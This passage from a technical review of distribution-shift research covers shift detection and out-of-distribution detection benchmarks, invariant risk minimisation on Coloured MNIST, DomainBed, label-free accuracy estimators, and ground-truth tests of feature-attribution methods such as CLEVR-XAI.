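It is near zero when images resemble the other sample as much as their own. The table shows the share of shifts detected at the 5% level, by the number of new images.

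| Reduction | Test | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | separate KS | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Untrained autoencoder | separate KS | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Trained autoencoder | separate KS | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| PCA | separate KS | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| None (raw pixels) | separate KS | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | not run |
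| Predicted class only | chi-squared | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Domain classifier | binomial | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

The class probabilities worked best overall. This surprised the researchers, because the theory behind BBSD assumes that only the label frequencies change, and most of these shifts changed the images. Separate tests did about as well as the joint test, despite the heavy correction for running many of them. The domain classifier did badly with few images, partly because it needs half of them for training.

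These averages depend on the mix of shifts. With 10,000 images, the winning method always detected the strongest noise but detected the weakest only 10% of the time. Knock-out shifts, which most resemble the dSprites example, were detected 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% of the time with 10,000.

The threshold formula roughly explains the second figure. Each class makes up about a tenth of the images, so removing all of it changes its share by 10 percentage points, removing half changes it by 4.7 points, and removing a tenth changes it by 0.9 points. With 10,000 images per sample, the threshold is about 2.4 points, so the test should detect two of the three knock-outs, which is close to the reported rate.

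The procedure also found a shift that nobody had constructed, between MNIST's training and test sets, which are supposed to be random samples of the same data. Many of the most unusual images were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set. A direct comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

The shift in MNIST is harmless, and so is another that the researchers made by splitting photographs of objects by viewing angle, so a detected shift doesn't always call for action. To estimate the damage, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the new images that the domain classifier ranks as most distinctive and checking the model's accuracy on those. This still requires labels, but far fewer than checking the whole sample.

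### Finding out which factor changed

A classifier's probabilities can miss a change in any factor that the classifier ignores. *Failing Conceptually* (Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) showed this on dSprites and Shapes3D. Its dSprites classifier identified the shape with 100% accuracy. When only the sizes or positions in the new sample changed, the predicted classes never revealed the shift, and the class probabilities did so only in some cases with large samples. PCA and random projections detected changes in position better, but they missed the removal of images of one shape, which the classifier's outputs revealed easily.

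Wijaya and colleagues instead trained a network with labels to predict every factor, and ran one test per factor. This found both kinds of shift. To rank the factors, they divided each factor's test statistic t by the total:

score of factor i = tᵢ / (t₁ + t₂ + … + t_k)

If size has a KS distance of 0.167 and the other four dSprites factors each have a distance of about 0.05 by chance, size scores 0.45. In the experiments, shape scored highest when images of one shape were removed, size when the sizes were changed, and the two positions when the shapes were moved. The scores add up to 1 even when nothing has changed, so they are meaningful only after a test has found a shift.

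The network predicted orientation on dSprites correctly 52% of the time, close to the maximum of about 58% that the symmetry of squares and ellipses allows. A shift in the orientation of squares could therefore go unnoticed.

This method needs labels for every factor. Disentangled latents could in principle do the same job with few or no labels, which is one of the more practical reasons to want them. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) pursue this idea for single camera images from cars in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*. In a driving simulator, they trained a network to steer in two scenes and then tested it in heavier rain. Its steering became erratic, and the car hit a wall at the side of the road. A detector that identifies rain as the cause would let the car switch to a controller that uses radar.

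Ramakrishna and colleagues train one β-VAE and search for the β and number of latents that give a high MIG. They select the most informative latents for detection and record which ones respond to scene features such as rain and brightness. They aim only for partial disentanglement because they consider full disentanglement extremely hard on real data. Their method still needs recorded scene features to compute the MIG.

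An unfamiliar value may also not show up in the latents. Schott and colleagues found that encoders tend to pull such values towards the training average, so an image of an unusually large shape may have ordinary latents. A test on a whole sample could still detect that too many images seem to have the same familiar size.

Identifying which factor changed doesn't show how the labels are affected. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) presents DetectShift, which uses some labels from the new data to test separately for changes in the inputs, the labels, the inputs given the label, and the label given the inputs. The tests use the same type of statistic, so a user can compare how large the changes are. In the dSprites example, the change in sizes is a covariate shift for a classifier of shapes.

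### Higher likelihood for foreign images

When only a single input is available, there is no second sample to compare with the old data. An obvious approach is to train a generative model on the old data and flag any input to which it assigns a low likelihood (probability density). Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this can fail completely. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher likelihood.

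| Glow trained on | Unseen images from the same dataset | Foreign images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

Images of house numbers have an average log-likelihood advantage of about 3,300 bits over CIFAR-10 images, which each consist of 3,072 values. A detector that flags low likelihoods would let the house numbers through and flag photographs of dogs and trucks. VAEs and PixelCNN, which generates images pixel by pixel, had the same problem. In the reverse case, a flow trained on house numbers behaved as expected and did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images.

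Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected a term in the flow's likelihood that measures how much the network stretches space around an image. This term was higher for the house numbers, while the rest of the likelihood was slightly higher for CIFAR-10. But when they trained a flow in which the term is the same for every image, the house numbers still had the higher likelihood. Averaging five models didn't help, and stopping the training earlier wouldn't have helped either.

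Their main explanation is that the house numbers vary less around nearly the same average image. A one-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose a model has learned a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the foreign data have mean 0 and variance 0.25. The log-likelihood of x is a constant minus x²/2, so its average is the constant minus 0.5 for the training data but only minus 0.125 for the foreign data. The foreign data win because they stay near the peak. For images, the researchers use the approximation

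average log p(foreign) − average log p(training) ≈ ½ · Tr[H · (Σ_foreign − Σ_training)]

H contains the second derivatives of log p at the shared average image, and the Σ are the covariances of the two datasets. For the flow with constant stretching, H makes the difference positive whenever the foreign data vary less in every colour channel, as the house numbers do. The theory also predicts that greyer copies of an image, which lie closer to the average, have a higher likelihood, and the researchers confirmed this.

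The approximation is crude, and the derivation doesn't cover ordinary Glow, VAEs or PixelCNN, but the general point applies to any data with many dimensions. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples lie about 55 units from the centre. The density is highest at the centre, although practically no samples fall there.

### Do OOD detectors answer the right question?

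Most current detectors use a classifier trained on the old data. Some flag inputs whose predicted class is uncertain. Others flag inputs whose *features*, the numbers in one of the classifier's last layers, are far from those of the training images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither method can work in general, because a classifier is trained only to tell its own classes apart and may not learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

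They illustrate this with deliberately small cases. They trained one network to distinguish cars from trucks, then showed it dogs. It classified many of them as trucks, with the same confidence it had for real trucks. In another network, trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because its training had never required it to tell them apart. A common distance-based detector scored an AUROC of 0.537 on the dogs. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random unfamiliar input a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5.

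A good classifier's uncertainty can also be high for familiar inputs, such as a photograph from the training distribution that contains objects from two classes.

The failures also occur at a larger scale. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on ImageNet against three foreign datasets. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, the most common uncertainty score also passed 66.5% of the foreign ones. Larger models help. On the hardest dataset, a related score passed 84.6% of foreign images with a small network and 44.8% with a very large version of DINOv2.

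To find out how much information the features contain, the researchers trained a linear classifier on both familiar and foreign images. Even with the large DINOv2, its error exceeded 5% on the hardest dataset. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate images that a linear one can't. They also found that the features that best revealed one foreign dataset often worked badly for another. This is more of a problem in practice, because it means a user can't choose the best features in advance.

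Adding an "anything else" class helps only if its examples resemble the inputs that turn up later. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as foreign but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

Li and colleagues use two bell curves to extend the argument to generative models. The familiar data have mean 0, the foreign data have mean 2, and both have variance 1. A model with mean μ and variance 1 fits the familiar data best at μ = 0. It detects foreign data best when μ is far below 0, because it then rates larger values as more suspicious. This shift in μ raises the AUROC from 0.855 to 0.921, even though the model then fits the familiar data very poorly.

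The badly fitted model's advantage in this example depends on where the foreign data lie. If their mean were −2, the same model would score only 0.079, while the accurate one would still score 0.855. A user who doesn't know where foreign data will come from should therefore prefer the accurate model. The example does show that the best detector depends on the foreign data. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is foreign are proportional to p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar), and a model of the familiar data gives only the denominator.

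### Changes that a detector should ignore

One way around this difficulty is to ask for less. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, look only for shifts that affect a particular model f. They combine the model's sensitivity to each input with a second model of the training density p:

score(x) = Δf(x) + ∇log p(x) · ∇f(x)

Here ∇ is the gradient and Δ is the sum of the second derivatives. Under mild conditions, the score averages zero on the training distribution. Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution in two dimensions and the model is f(x) = x₁ − x₂. The score is then x₂ − x₁. If both inputs rise by 1, the model's output doesn't change and the average score stays at zero. If x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ falls by 1, the average score falls by 2. Kozyra and Reinert confirmed this pattern in a similar experiment. The score tracked the model's error, while a score based on density alone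 hardly depended on the direction of the shift.

The shape classifier did not reveal a change in size, but by this standard that is acceptable, provided that the classifier remained accurate. Wijaya and colleagues count it as a failure, and it is one for someone who wants to know how the data are changing.

In a related task, a detector must flag some changes and ignore others. DiagViB-6 (Eulig et al., 2021) contains MNIST digits with adjustable hue, lightness, texture, position and scale. Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues used it in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (2023) to test six anomaly detectors trained on images of a single digit. At test time, the detectors had to flag every other digit while the researchers changed zero to four of the other factors. All six did worse as more factors changed.

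The training images came from two environments that differed in all the adjustable factors. Carvalho and colleagues added a penalty on the MMD between the representations of the two environments, so that the detectors would learn to ignore those factors. The penalty made the detectors more robust, but it requires knowing which environment each image came from. If it is too strong, it also removes the information that distinguishes the digits.

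The benchmark can't be used to determine which changes matter, because the researchers chose to label a new digit an anomaly and a new hue a nuisance. In a factory that prints coloured digits, a new hue might be the anomaly and a new digit the nuisance.

### Shifts of known size and kind

DiagViB-6 measures the size of a shift by counting factors, which treats a slight change of hue like a complete change of texture. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, offer a finer scale on more realistic images. They use an image generator that turns random noise into pictures resembling CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, and take the training and test images from different regions of the noise. The intensity of the shift is the share of the test region that lies outside the training region:

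intensity = 1 − |training region ∩ test region| / |test region|

In their "overlap" version, each region is half of a sphere, and the researchers rotate one half against the other. A 45-degree rotation gives an intensity of 0.25, and a 90-degree rotation gives 0.5. They also extend the test region beyond the training half, or train on noise close to the centre and test on noise farther out.

Friedman and Chowers measured the accuracy of classifiers and did not test detection. Accuracy fell steadily as intensity increased, even though the images looked almost the same to people. The data would also suit tests of detectors, particularly on whole samples, since at an intensity of 0.25 three quarters of the test images come from the training region and are not out of distribution individually. But the regions of noise have no names, unlike the factors of dSprites, so a detector can't identify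 what has changed in terms a user would understand.

The kind of shift matters as well as its size, because a user might clean up noisy images but retrain the model on a new kind of object. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues tested whether common detectors can tell such cases apart in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the detectors separated most foreign images from familiar ones. But the scores for different kinds of foreign image, such as digits and butterflies, overlapped too heavily to identify the kind reliably.

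Jaziri and colleagues also prove that any detector that reduces an input to one number has blind spots, unless that number identifies the input almost completely. For example, a dSprites detector that depends only on a shape's size would give the same distribution of scores for the original data, a sample with all the shapes on the left, and a sample with all of them on the right.

Their own method, DISC, uses a diffusion model trained on the familiar data. It adds different amounts of noise to an input, uses the model to remove it, and compares the result with the original using several measures of similarity. Some measures are more sensitive to flipped or partly covered images, and others to unfamiliar content, so a classifier can predict the kind of shift from the full list of measurements. On images and tables, DISC matched or beat leading detectors at ordinary detection and could also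 identify the kind of shift. The proof doesn't guarantee this advantage, since the same construction works against any list of numbers that discards information about the input, although a longer list leaves fewer shifts undetectable.

### From constructed to natural shifts

Mostly indirect evidence suggests that a detector that ranks high on constructed shifts may not rank high on natural ones. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared many detectors on four sets of photographs and grouped the out-of-distribution datasets by their similarity to the training images. On convolutional networks, detectors that use the margin between class scores did best when the out-of-distribution images were similar to the training images. Detectors that use distances between features became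 more competitive as the images grew more different. On vision transformers, other detectors led, mainly ones that measure how much of a feature vector lies outside its usual directions.

Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of the same network, each trained differently on ImageNet. No detector was best for all of them. Because the ranking depends on how the network was trained, a ranking from a small network trained on dSprites probably won't hold for a large one trained on photographs.

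The rankings are partly predictable, though. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how tightly a network's features cluster by class and used this to predict which detectors would suit it, without any foreign data. They fitted the prediction on one type of convolutional network and applied it to another. Compared with any single fixed choice, the recommended detectors reduced the average shortfall from the best available detector by 55 to 80%.

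An improvement to a detector may carry over to collected data better than a ranking of detectors does. Carvalho and colleagues tested their penalty on two collected datasets besides DiagViB-6. It raised AUROC by 2 to 8 percentage points on Camelyon17, where the test tumour images came from unfamiliar hospitals, and by 5 to 15 points on Waterbirds, where nearly all the training images show water birds on a land background. They note that the penalty worked best when they had created the environments by changing the factors directly, and that it helps less when environments are less clearly separated.

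## Coloured MNIST and the gap between constructed and natural shifts

Some researchers try to train classifiers that keep working when a correlation breaks, rather than only detecting the shift. Coloured MNIST is a well-known small test for such classifiers. It contains one exaggerated shift and little else, so success on it may not carry over to natural shifts.

### Why a classifier prefers colour

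Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made Coloured MNIST from MNIST's handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Next they coloured each image red or green. Red goes with a final label of 1, and green with 0, in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

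The program flips a quarter of the labels, and a digit's shape doesn't show whether its label was flipped. A rule based on shape alone therefore can't exceed 75% accuracy, even if it reads every digit correctly.

| Rule | 80% training set | 90% training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In training, the best guess from shape and colour together still follows the colour whenever the two disagree. For a red 2, the shape favours label 0 by 3 to 1, while the colour favours label 1 by 4 to 1 in one training set and 9 to 1 in the other. Together they favour label 1 by 4 to 3 in the first set and 3 to 1 in the second. In the test set, the colour favours label 0 by 9 to 1, so guessing label 1 for a red 2 is wrong 27 times out of 28.

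The flipped labels are essential to the design. Without them, shape would predict every training label correctly, and relying on colour would give a classifier little advantage.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Ordinary training lowers the average error over all the training images, regardless of which training set they came from. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) also uses the difference between the sets. A red image has label 1 in about 80% of cases in one set and 90% in the other, so no single estimate based on colour is best in both, but one based on shape can be. IRM looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training set.

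Searching for such a representation directly is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues use a penalty:

loss = Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ is the model's output, Rₑ is its error on training set e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative measures whether multiplying all the outputs by a number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the error on that set. If it would, the model is not yet optimal for that set.

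A small example uses labels of −1 and 1 and half the squared error as the loss. If the model outputs c for red and −c for green, the derivative is c(c − 0.6) in the 80% set and c(c − 0.8) in the 90% set. Only c = 0 makes both zero, so the penalty rules out using colour. If the model instead outputs c or −c according to shape, the derivative is c(c − 0.5) in both sets, so c = 0.5 satisfies the penalty.

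The results on real images were close to what this predicts.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

Predicting from colour alone would score about 85% in training, so the first network must have memorised some of the exceptions. IRM came within about six points of the greyscale baseline. That baseline requires knowing in advance that colour is the problem, whereas IRM requires only a record of which training set each image came from.

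### Who chooses the settings?

IRM's 66.9% also depended on the test set through the choice of settings. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRM and kept the network whose lowest accuracy across the training and test sets was highest, but chose the settings for ordinary training arbitrarily. A user who expects an unknown shift has no such test set for choosing settings.

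Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both worked on IRM, examined this problem on a large scale in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their testbed, DomainBed, is for *domain generalisation*, in which a model learns from several sources of data, called domains, and makes predictions for a new one. It included nine methods, counting ordinary training, and seven datasets: Coloured MNIST, rotated MNIST digits, and five collections of pictures. One collection has wild animals photographed at different places, and another has the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

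They held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random settings per method, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They chose among the settings in three ways: with images set aside from the training domains, by leaving out one training domain at a time, and with images from the test domain. Whichever way they chose, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

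The table compares ordinary training with IRM. The last two columns are averages over the five picture collections, calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Settings chosen with | Reversed colours: ordinary | Reversed colours: IRM | Pictures: ordinary | Pictures: IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare training-domain images | 10.0% | 10.1% | 63.8% | 62.5% |
| A left-out training domain | 10.0% | 10.0% | 62.9% | 61.2% |
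| Test-domain images | 30.0% | 65.2% | 65.3% | 63.2% |

On Coloured MNIST, IRM's advantage disappears unless researchers use test images to choose the settings. On held-out images from the training domains, a network that follows colour scores about 85% and one that ignores it scores at most 75%, so choosing settings by this score rejects the networks that IRM is supposed to find. Holding out a whole training domain doesn't help, because colour still predicts the label there and IRM is left with only one domain to train on and no other to compare it with.

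The last row is fairer to IRM than it may look, because every method had the same access to test images. IRM did best on the reversed colours by a wide margin, and the runner-up scored 50.2%. So IRM can produce a network that has learned the shape rule, but it doesn't show which network that is.

IRM had no such advantage over ordinary training on the picture collections, even with settings chosen on test images. Most of its deficit came from DomainNet. On the other four collections, the two methods were about equal when settings were chosen on spare training images. With settings chosen on test images, IRM's average over all seven datasets was slightly higher than that of ordinary training (69.2% against 68.9%), but the entire lead came from Coloured MNIST.

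### Cases in which the penalty fails

Kamath and colleagues reduced Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, so that they could calculate the best solutions exactly. With the original percentages, the penalty leads to the shape rule. They then flipped only 10% of the labels and made colour agree with the label in 80% of cases in one training set and 75% in the other. This made shape the better clue, but the penalty made the model rely on colour more than ordinary training does. The table shows half the squared error.

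| Rule | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 75% | Test: colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Practical IRM, strongest penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The penalised model outputs about 0.96 when shape and colour both point to label 1, and 0.29 when shape points to label 1 but colour doesn't. In both training sets, the first output is slightly too high and the second is too low. The penalty measures only the effect of rescaling all the outputs together, in which the two errors cancel. Adding training sets doesn't fix this as long as colour disagrees with the label in fewer than 28% of the cases in each.

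This failure is milder than the losses suggest, because all three rules pick labels by shape and so have the same accuracy. They differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with these percentages, IRM did about as badly as ordinary training. The gap became clearer when they gave the network the colour separately from the digit.

The number of training sets can matter more. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied data in which some features have a stable link to the label and others have a link that varies between environments (training or test conditions). If the features combine linearly, IRM finds the stable ones when there are more training environments than varying features. Otherwise it relies on the varying ones. Coloured MNIST has two training sets and one varying feature, so it is an easy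 case by this count. A collection of photographs may have hundreds of varying features in its backgrounds and lighting, but it usually comes from a handful of sources.

Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that some nonlinear models nearly satisfy IRM's objective and look almost perfect in training, but behave like ordinary models on test data that differ enough from the training data. If the correlations reverse, their accuracy is close to zero. The proof does not show that training would find these models.

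Another experiment suggests that the original result depends on how the colours vary. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) gives each label two colours, mixed 60 to 40 in one training set and 40 to 60 in the other. The original IRM code did no better than ordinary training, while the greyscale baseline worked perfectly. The theory predicts IRM's failure if the two labels shared no colours, because colour would then have identified the label equally well in both training sets, and IRM would not have penalised a model for using it.

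### The case for invariance

IRM's defenders can reply that DomainBed mostly tests cases where the method was never supposed to help. Arjovsky and colleagues expected ordinary training to do well when people label pictures by looking at them, because a picture of a cow gets the label "cow" wherever it was taken. They saw more use for IRM when the label comes from another source, such as a biopsy result that a model has to predict from an X-ray. Most of DomainBed's datasets are of the first kind, so it is unsurprising that IRM ties with ordinary training on the benchmark.

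Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also write that their result doesn't refute earlier work, since competing methods might improve with further tuning. In the two-bit example, the error comes only from the practical penalty, since IRM in its exact form selects shape.

This reply seems right about the picture collections, but it gives the user of the X-ray model no way to set λ. Little had changed by 2025, when *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues) reported that no method had shown a significant improvement over ordinary training.

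### Blur, noise and shifts that nobody designed

Another common way to construct a shift is to damage the images. ImageNet-C, for example, applies 19 kinds of damage, including blur and noise, to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. The labels stay correct, and researchers know exactly what changed. Natural shifts come from collecting new images. ImageNet-V2 attempts to repeat the original collection process, and ObjectNet contains photographs of objects taken from unusual angles.

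Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared the two kinds of shift using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. Better models tend to do better on every test, so comparing raw accuracies would make robustness seem to carry over even if it didn't. They therefore measured *effective robustness*:

effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy expected from the model's score on the standard test

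Suppose models that score 75% on the standard test usually score 63% on a new set of photographs. A model that scores 75% on the standard test and 66% on the new photographs then has an effective robustness of 3 points. By this measure, robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Most training techniques meant to make models robust gave no benefit on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets.

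Wiles and colleagues likewise found that controlled datasets were a poor guide to which method works best on collected ones. Constructed images can still help in training. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a review by Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), describes a study that added many simulated pictures of military vehicles to a small set of real ones. Detection improved, and improved further when the simulated pictures varied more.

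### Predicting accuracy without labels

If no training method reliably prevents the loss of accuracy under a shift, it would still help to know how large the loss is. Accuracy estimators try to predict a model's accuracy on new images without labels. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is a simple one. If a model classifies 90% of familiar images correctly, ATC finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on 90% of those images. If the model exceeds that level on 70% of the new images, its estimated accuracy on them is 70%.

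Yu and colleagues tested ten estimators on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they measured how closely each estimator's ranking of the models matched their ranking by true accuracy, using a rank correlation where 1 is a perfect match. They counted an estimator as effective if its correlation exceeded 0.7.

| Dataset | Shift | Average correlation | Effective estimators |
|---|---|---|---|
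| CIFAR-10-C | artificial damage | 0.75 | 9 of 10 |
| CIFAR-100-C | artificial damage | 0.71 | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNet-C | artificial damage | 0.58 | 4 of 10 |
| TinyImageNet-C | artificial damage | 0.47 | 2 of 10 |
| NICO++ | new backgrounds | 0.71 | 9 of 10 |
| ImageNet-V2 | new collection | 0.57 | 5 of 10 |
| iWildCam | new camera locations | 0.33 | 0 of 10 |
| Camelyon17 | new hospitals | 0.19 | 2 of 10 |
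| CelebA | a rare group of people | 0.04 | 0 of 10 |

One estimator lowers these averages because its score usually falls as accuracy rises. On CIFAR-10-C its correlation was −0.83, so reversing the score's sign would have made it effective there.

Yu and colleagues conclude that current estimators do well on synthetic damage but generally fail on natural shifts. Their results support this only loosely. Nine estimators worked on the natural backgrounds of NICO++, but only two worked on the artificial damage of TinyImageNet-C. For both ImageNet-based sets of damaged images, the researchers used only the strongest damage. Yu and colleagues suggest that NICO++ is easier because new backgrounds change the images a lot but hardly change how they relate to their labels.

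The worst results came from datasets with a spurious correlation. In CelebA, most blond people in the training images are women, and models confidently classify blond men as not blond. Five estimators still worked fairly well when Yu and colleagues tested single categories of another dataset, without such a correlation, so small group size isn't the problem.

On Coloured MNIST, a network that uses only colour gives all images of the same colour the same confidence, in both training and test. About half the images are red in each set, so ATC would still estimate an accuracy of 85%, while the true figure is 10%. A shift detector that used only this network's outputs would also miss the change.

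### Does a rank carry over?

An estimator can do worse on natural shifts and still keep its rank among the others. I averaged each estimator's correlations in Yu and colleagues' results separately over the four artificially damaged sets and the 22 sets of collected images, leaving out two text datasets and the partly synthetic Waterbirds. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.72. The top three in both are ATC; COTT, which compares the predicted labels with the label frequencies in the old data; and an estimator based on how often models agree with each other.

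The order changes more lower in the ranking. An estimator that measures how far apart a model's predicted classes lie rises from ninth to fourth. Another, based on the drop in average confidence, moves only from seventh to ninth, but its average correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.19.

A newer comparison measures the error in the estimated accuracy itself. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose FRAP in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*. FRAP combines a model's predictions with those of a large outside model, CLIP or SigLIP, and uses the result in place of the missing labels. They report results separately for synthetic and natural shifts. The table averages these over CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a 200-class version of ImageNet, and ranks each estimator among the 11 versions tested.

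| Estimator | Synthetic: error in points (rank) | Natural: error in points (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| ProjNorm | 6.85 (1) | 10.20 (7) |
| COT | 7.10 (2) | 8.49 (5) |
| FRAP with CLIP | 7.35 (3) | 3.94 (1) |
| COTT | 7.44 (4) | 7.52 (3) |
| FRAP with SigLIP | 8.86 (5) | 6.09 (2) |
| ATC, entropy version | 11.20 (7) | 7.89 (4) |
| Average confidence | 12.89 (8) | 10.72 (8) |

The two rankings again have a correlation of about 0.7, and the same four estimators come last in both, in the same order. Eight of the 11 estimators had smaller errors on natural shifts, so these shifts were not harder by this measure. FRAP's large gain on natural shifts may come from CLIP's training on a huge variety of real photographs, which would help less with heavily damaged ones.

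Both comparisons suggest that synthetic shifts are useful for ruling out weak estimators but unreliable for choosing the best one. ProjNorm did best on synthetic shifts, but its error on natural shifts was more than twice that of FRAP with CLIP. However, four pairs of datasets is a small sample, and the top estimators on synthetic shifts were within a point of each other.

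## Testing explanation methods against known answers

Training accuracy and confidence don't show whether a network classifies Coloured MNIST by colour, but an explanation of its predictions might. *Feature attribution* methods assign each part of an input a share of the model's output, usually drawn as a heatmap for images. Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, so users need to know which ones to trust. Synthetic images are useful for testing the methods because their makers know what determines the label, but a trained model may use something else.

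### When a heatmap marks the background

Suppose every heart in a training set has a striped background and every square has a dotted one. Let s be 1 for a heart and −1 for a square, and let b be 1 for stripes and −1 for dots. A model answers "heart" when this output is positive:

output = w_s · s + w_b · b

In training, the shape variable s and the background variable b are always equal, so only the sum of their weights affects the output. A model with weights (1, 0) uses only the shape and a model with weights (0, 1) uses only the background, but both give the same output for every training image.

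A correct heatmap for the second model lies entirely on the background. A benchmark that treats the shape as the right answer would give that heatmap a score of zero, and it would give a perfect score to a method that highlights the most prominent object without using the model. To tell the two models apart, a researcher has to break the link between shape and background, for example with an image of a heart on dots, for which the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs −1.

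In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) trained networks on similar images of cut-out shapes on textured backgrounds. When all combinations were equally common, three attribution methods placed about 95% of their attribution on the shape. When particular shapes mostly appeared on particular backgrounds, the figure fell to about 50%. The researchers conclude that the second network had learned to use the background. That is plausible, but without a test on swapped backgrounds, the main evidence for it is the attributions themselves.

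A vision transformer was harder to interpret because only about 70% of the attribution fell on the shape, even when the backgrounds carried no information about the label. The transformer may have used the background anyway, or the explanation methods may be less accurate for transformers.

### Questions about one object

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses a task that leaves less room for shortcuts. A network sees a CLEVR scene of 3 to 10 solid objects on a plain grey surface and answers a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each question is also a small program that finds the target object in the scene's records. The researchers get exact outlines by rendering each scene a second time with the lights off and a different flat colour for every object.

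The benchmark has 39,761 questions with a single target and 100,000 that are more complicated. Different questions about the same scene have different targets, so a method can't succeed by always marking the same object. On ordinary photographs, always pointing at the centre works well.

The main score is the share of attribution that lands on the target:

mass accuracy = attribution inside the target / attribution in the whole image

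A second score takes the K top-ranked pixels, where K is the number of pixels in the target, and counts how many lie inside the target. If one pixel outside the target holds half of all the attribution, mass accuracy can't exceed 0.5, but the second score hardly changes.

The table shows mass accuracy for some of the ten methods, on single-target questions that the network answered correctly. "Large targets" have more than 1,000 pixels.

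| Method | How it works | All targets | Large targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | passes the output back through the layers in proportion to each unit's contribution | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | averages the gradient between a baseline image and the input | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input | 0.60 | 0.80 |
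| Gradient | measures how the output responds to a small change in each pixel | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value | 0.43 | 0.77 |

LRP, which Samek co-invented, clearly performed best. Deconvnet and Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, did far worse than the other methods. Integrated gradients ranked above the plain gradient overall but below it on large targets, so part of the ranking reflects performance on small objects.

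The ranking also depends on settings. Integrated gradients gives pixel i the attribution

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average gradient on the straight path from x′ to x

where x′ is the baseline image. A pixel that equals the baseline gets zero, whatever the network does with it. With the usual black baseline, the method scored only 0.27. It reached 0.71 with the average colour of the training images, probably because that colour is close to the grey of the background and so removes the background from the heatmap. This helps when the background is useless, but it would hide a network's reliance on a grey background. Arras and colleagues chose each method's best settings with the same correct answers that they used for scoring, which a user with unlabelled images can't do.

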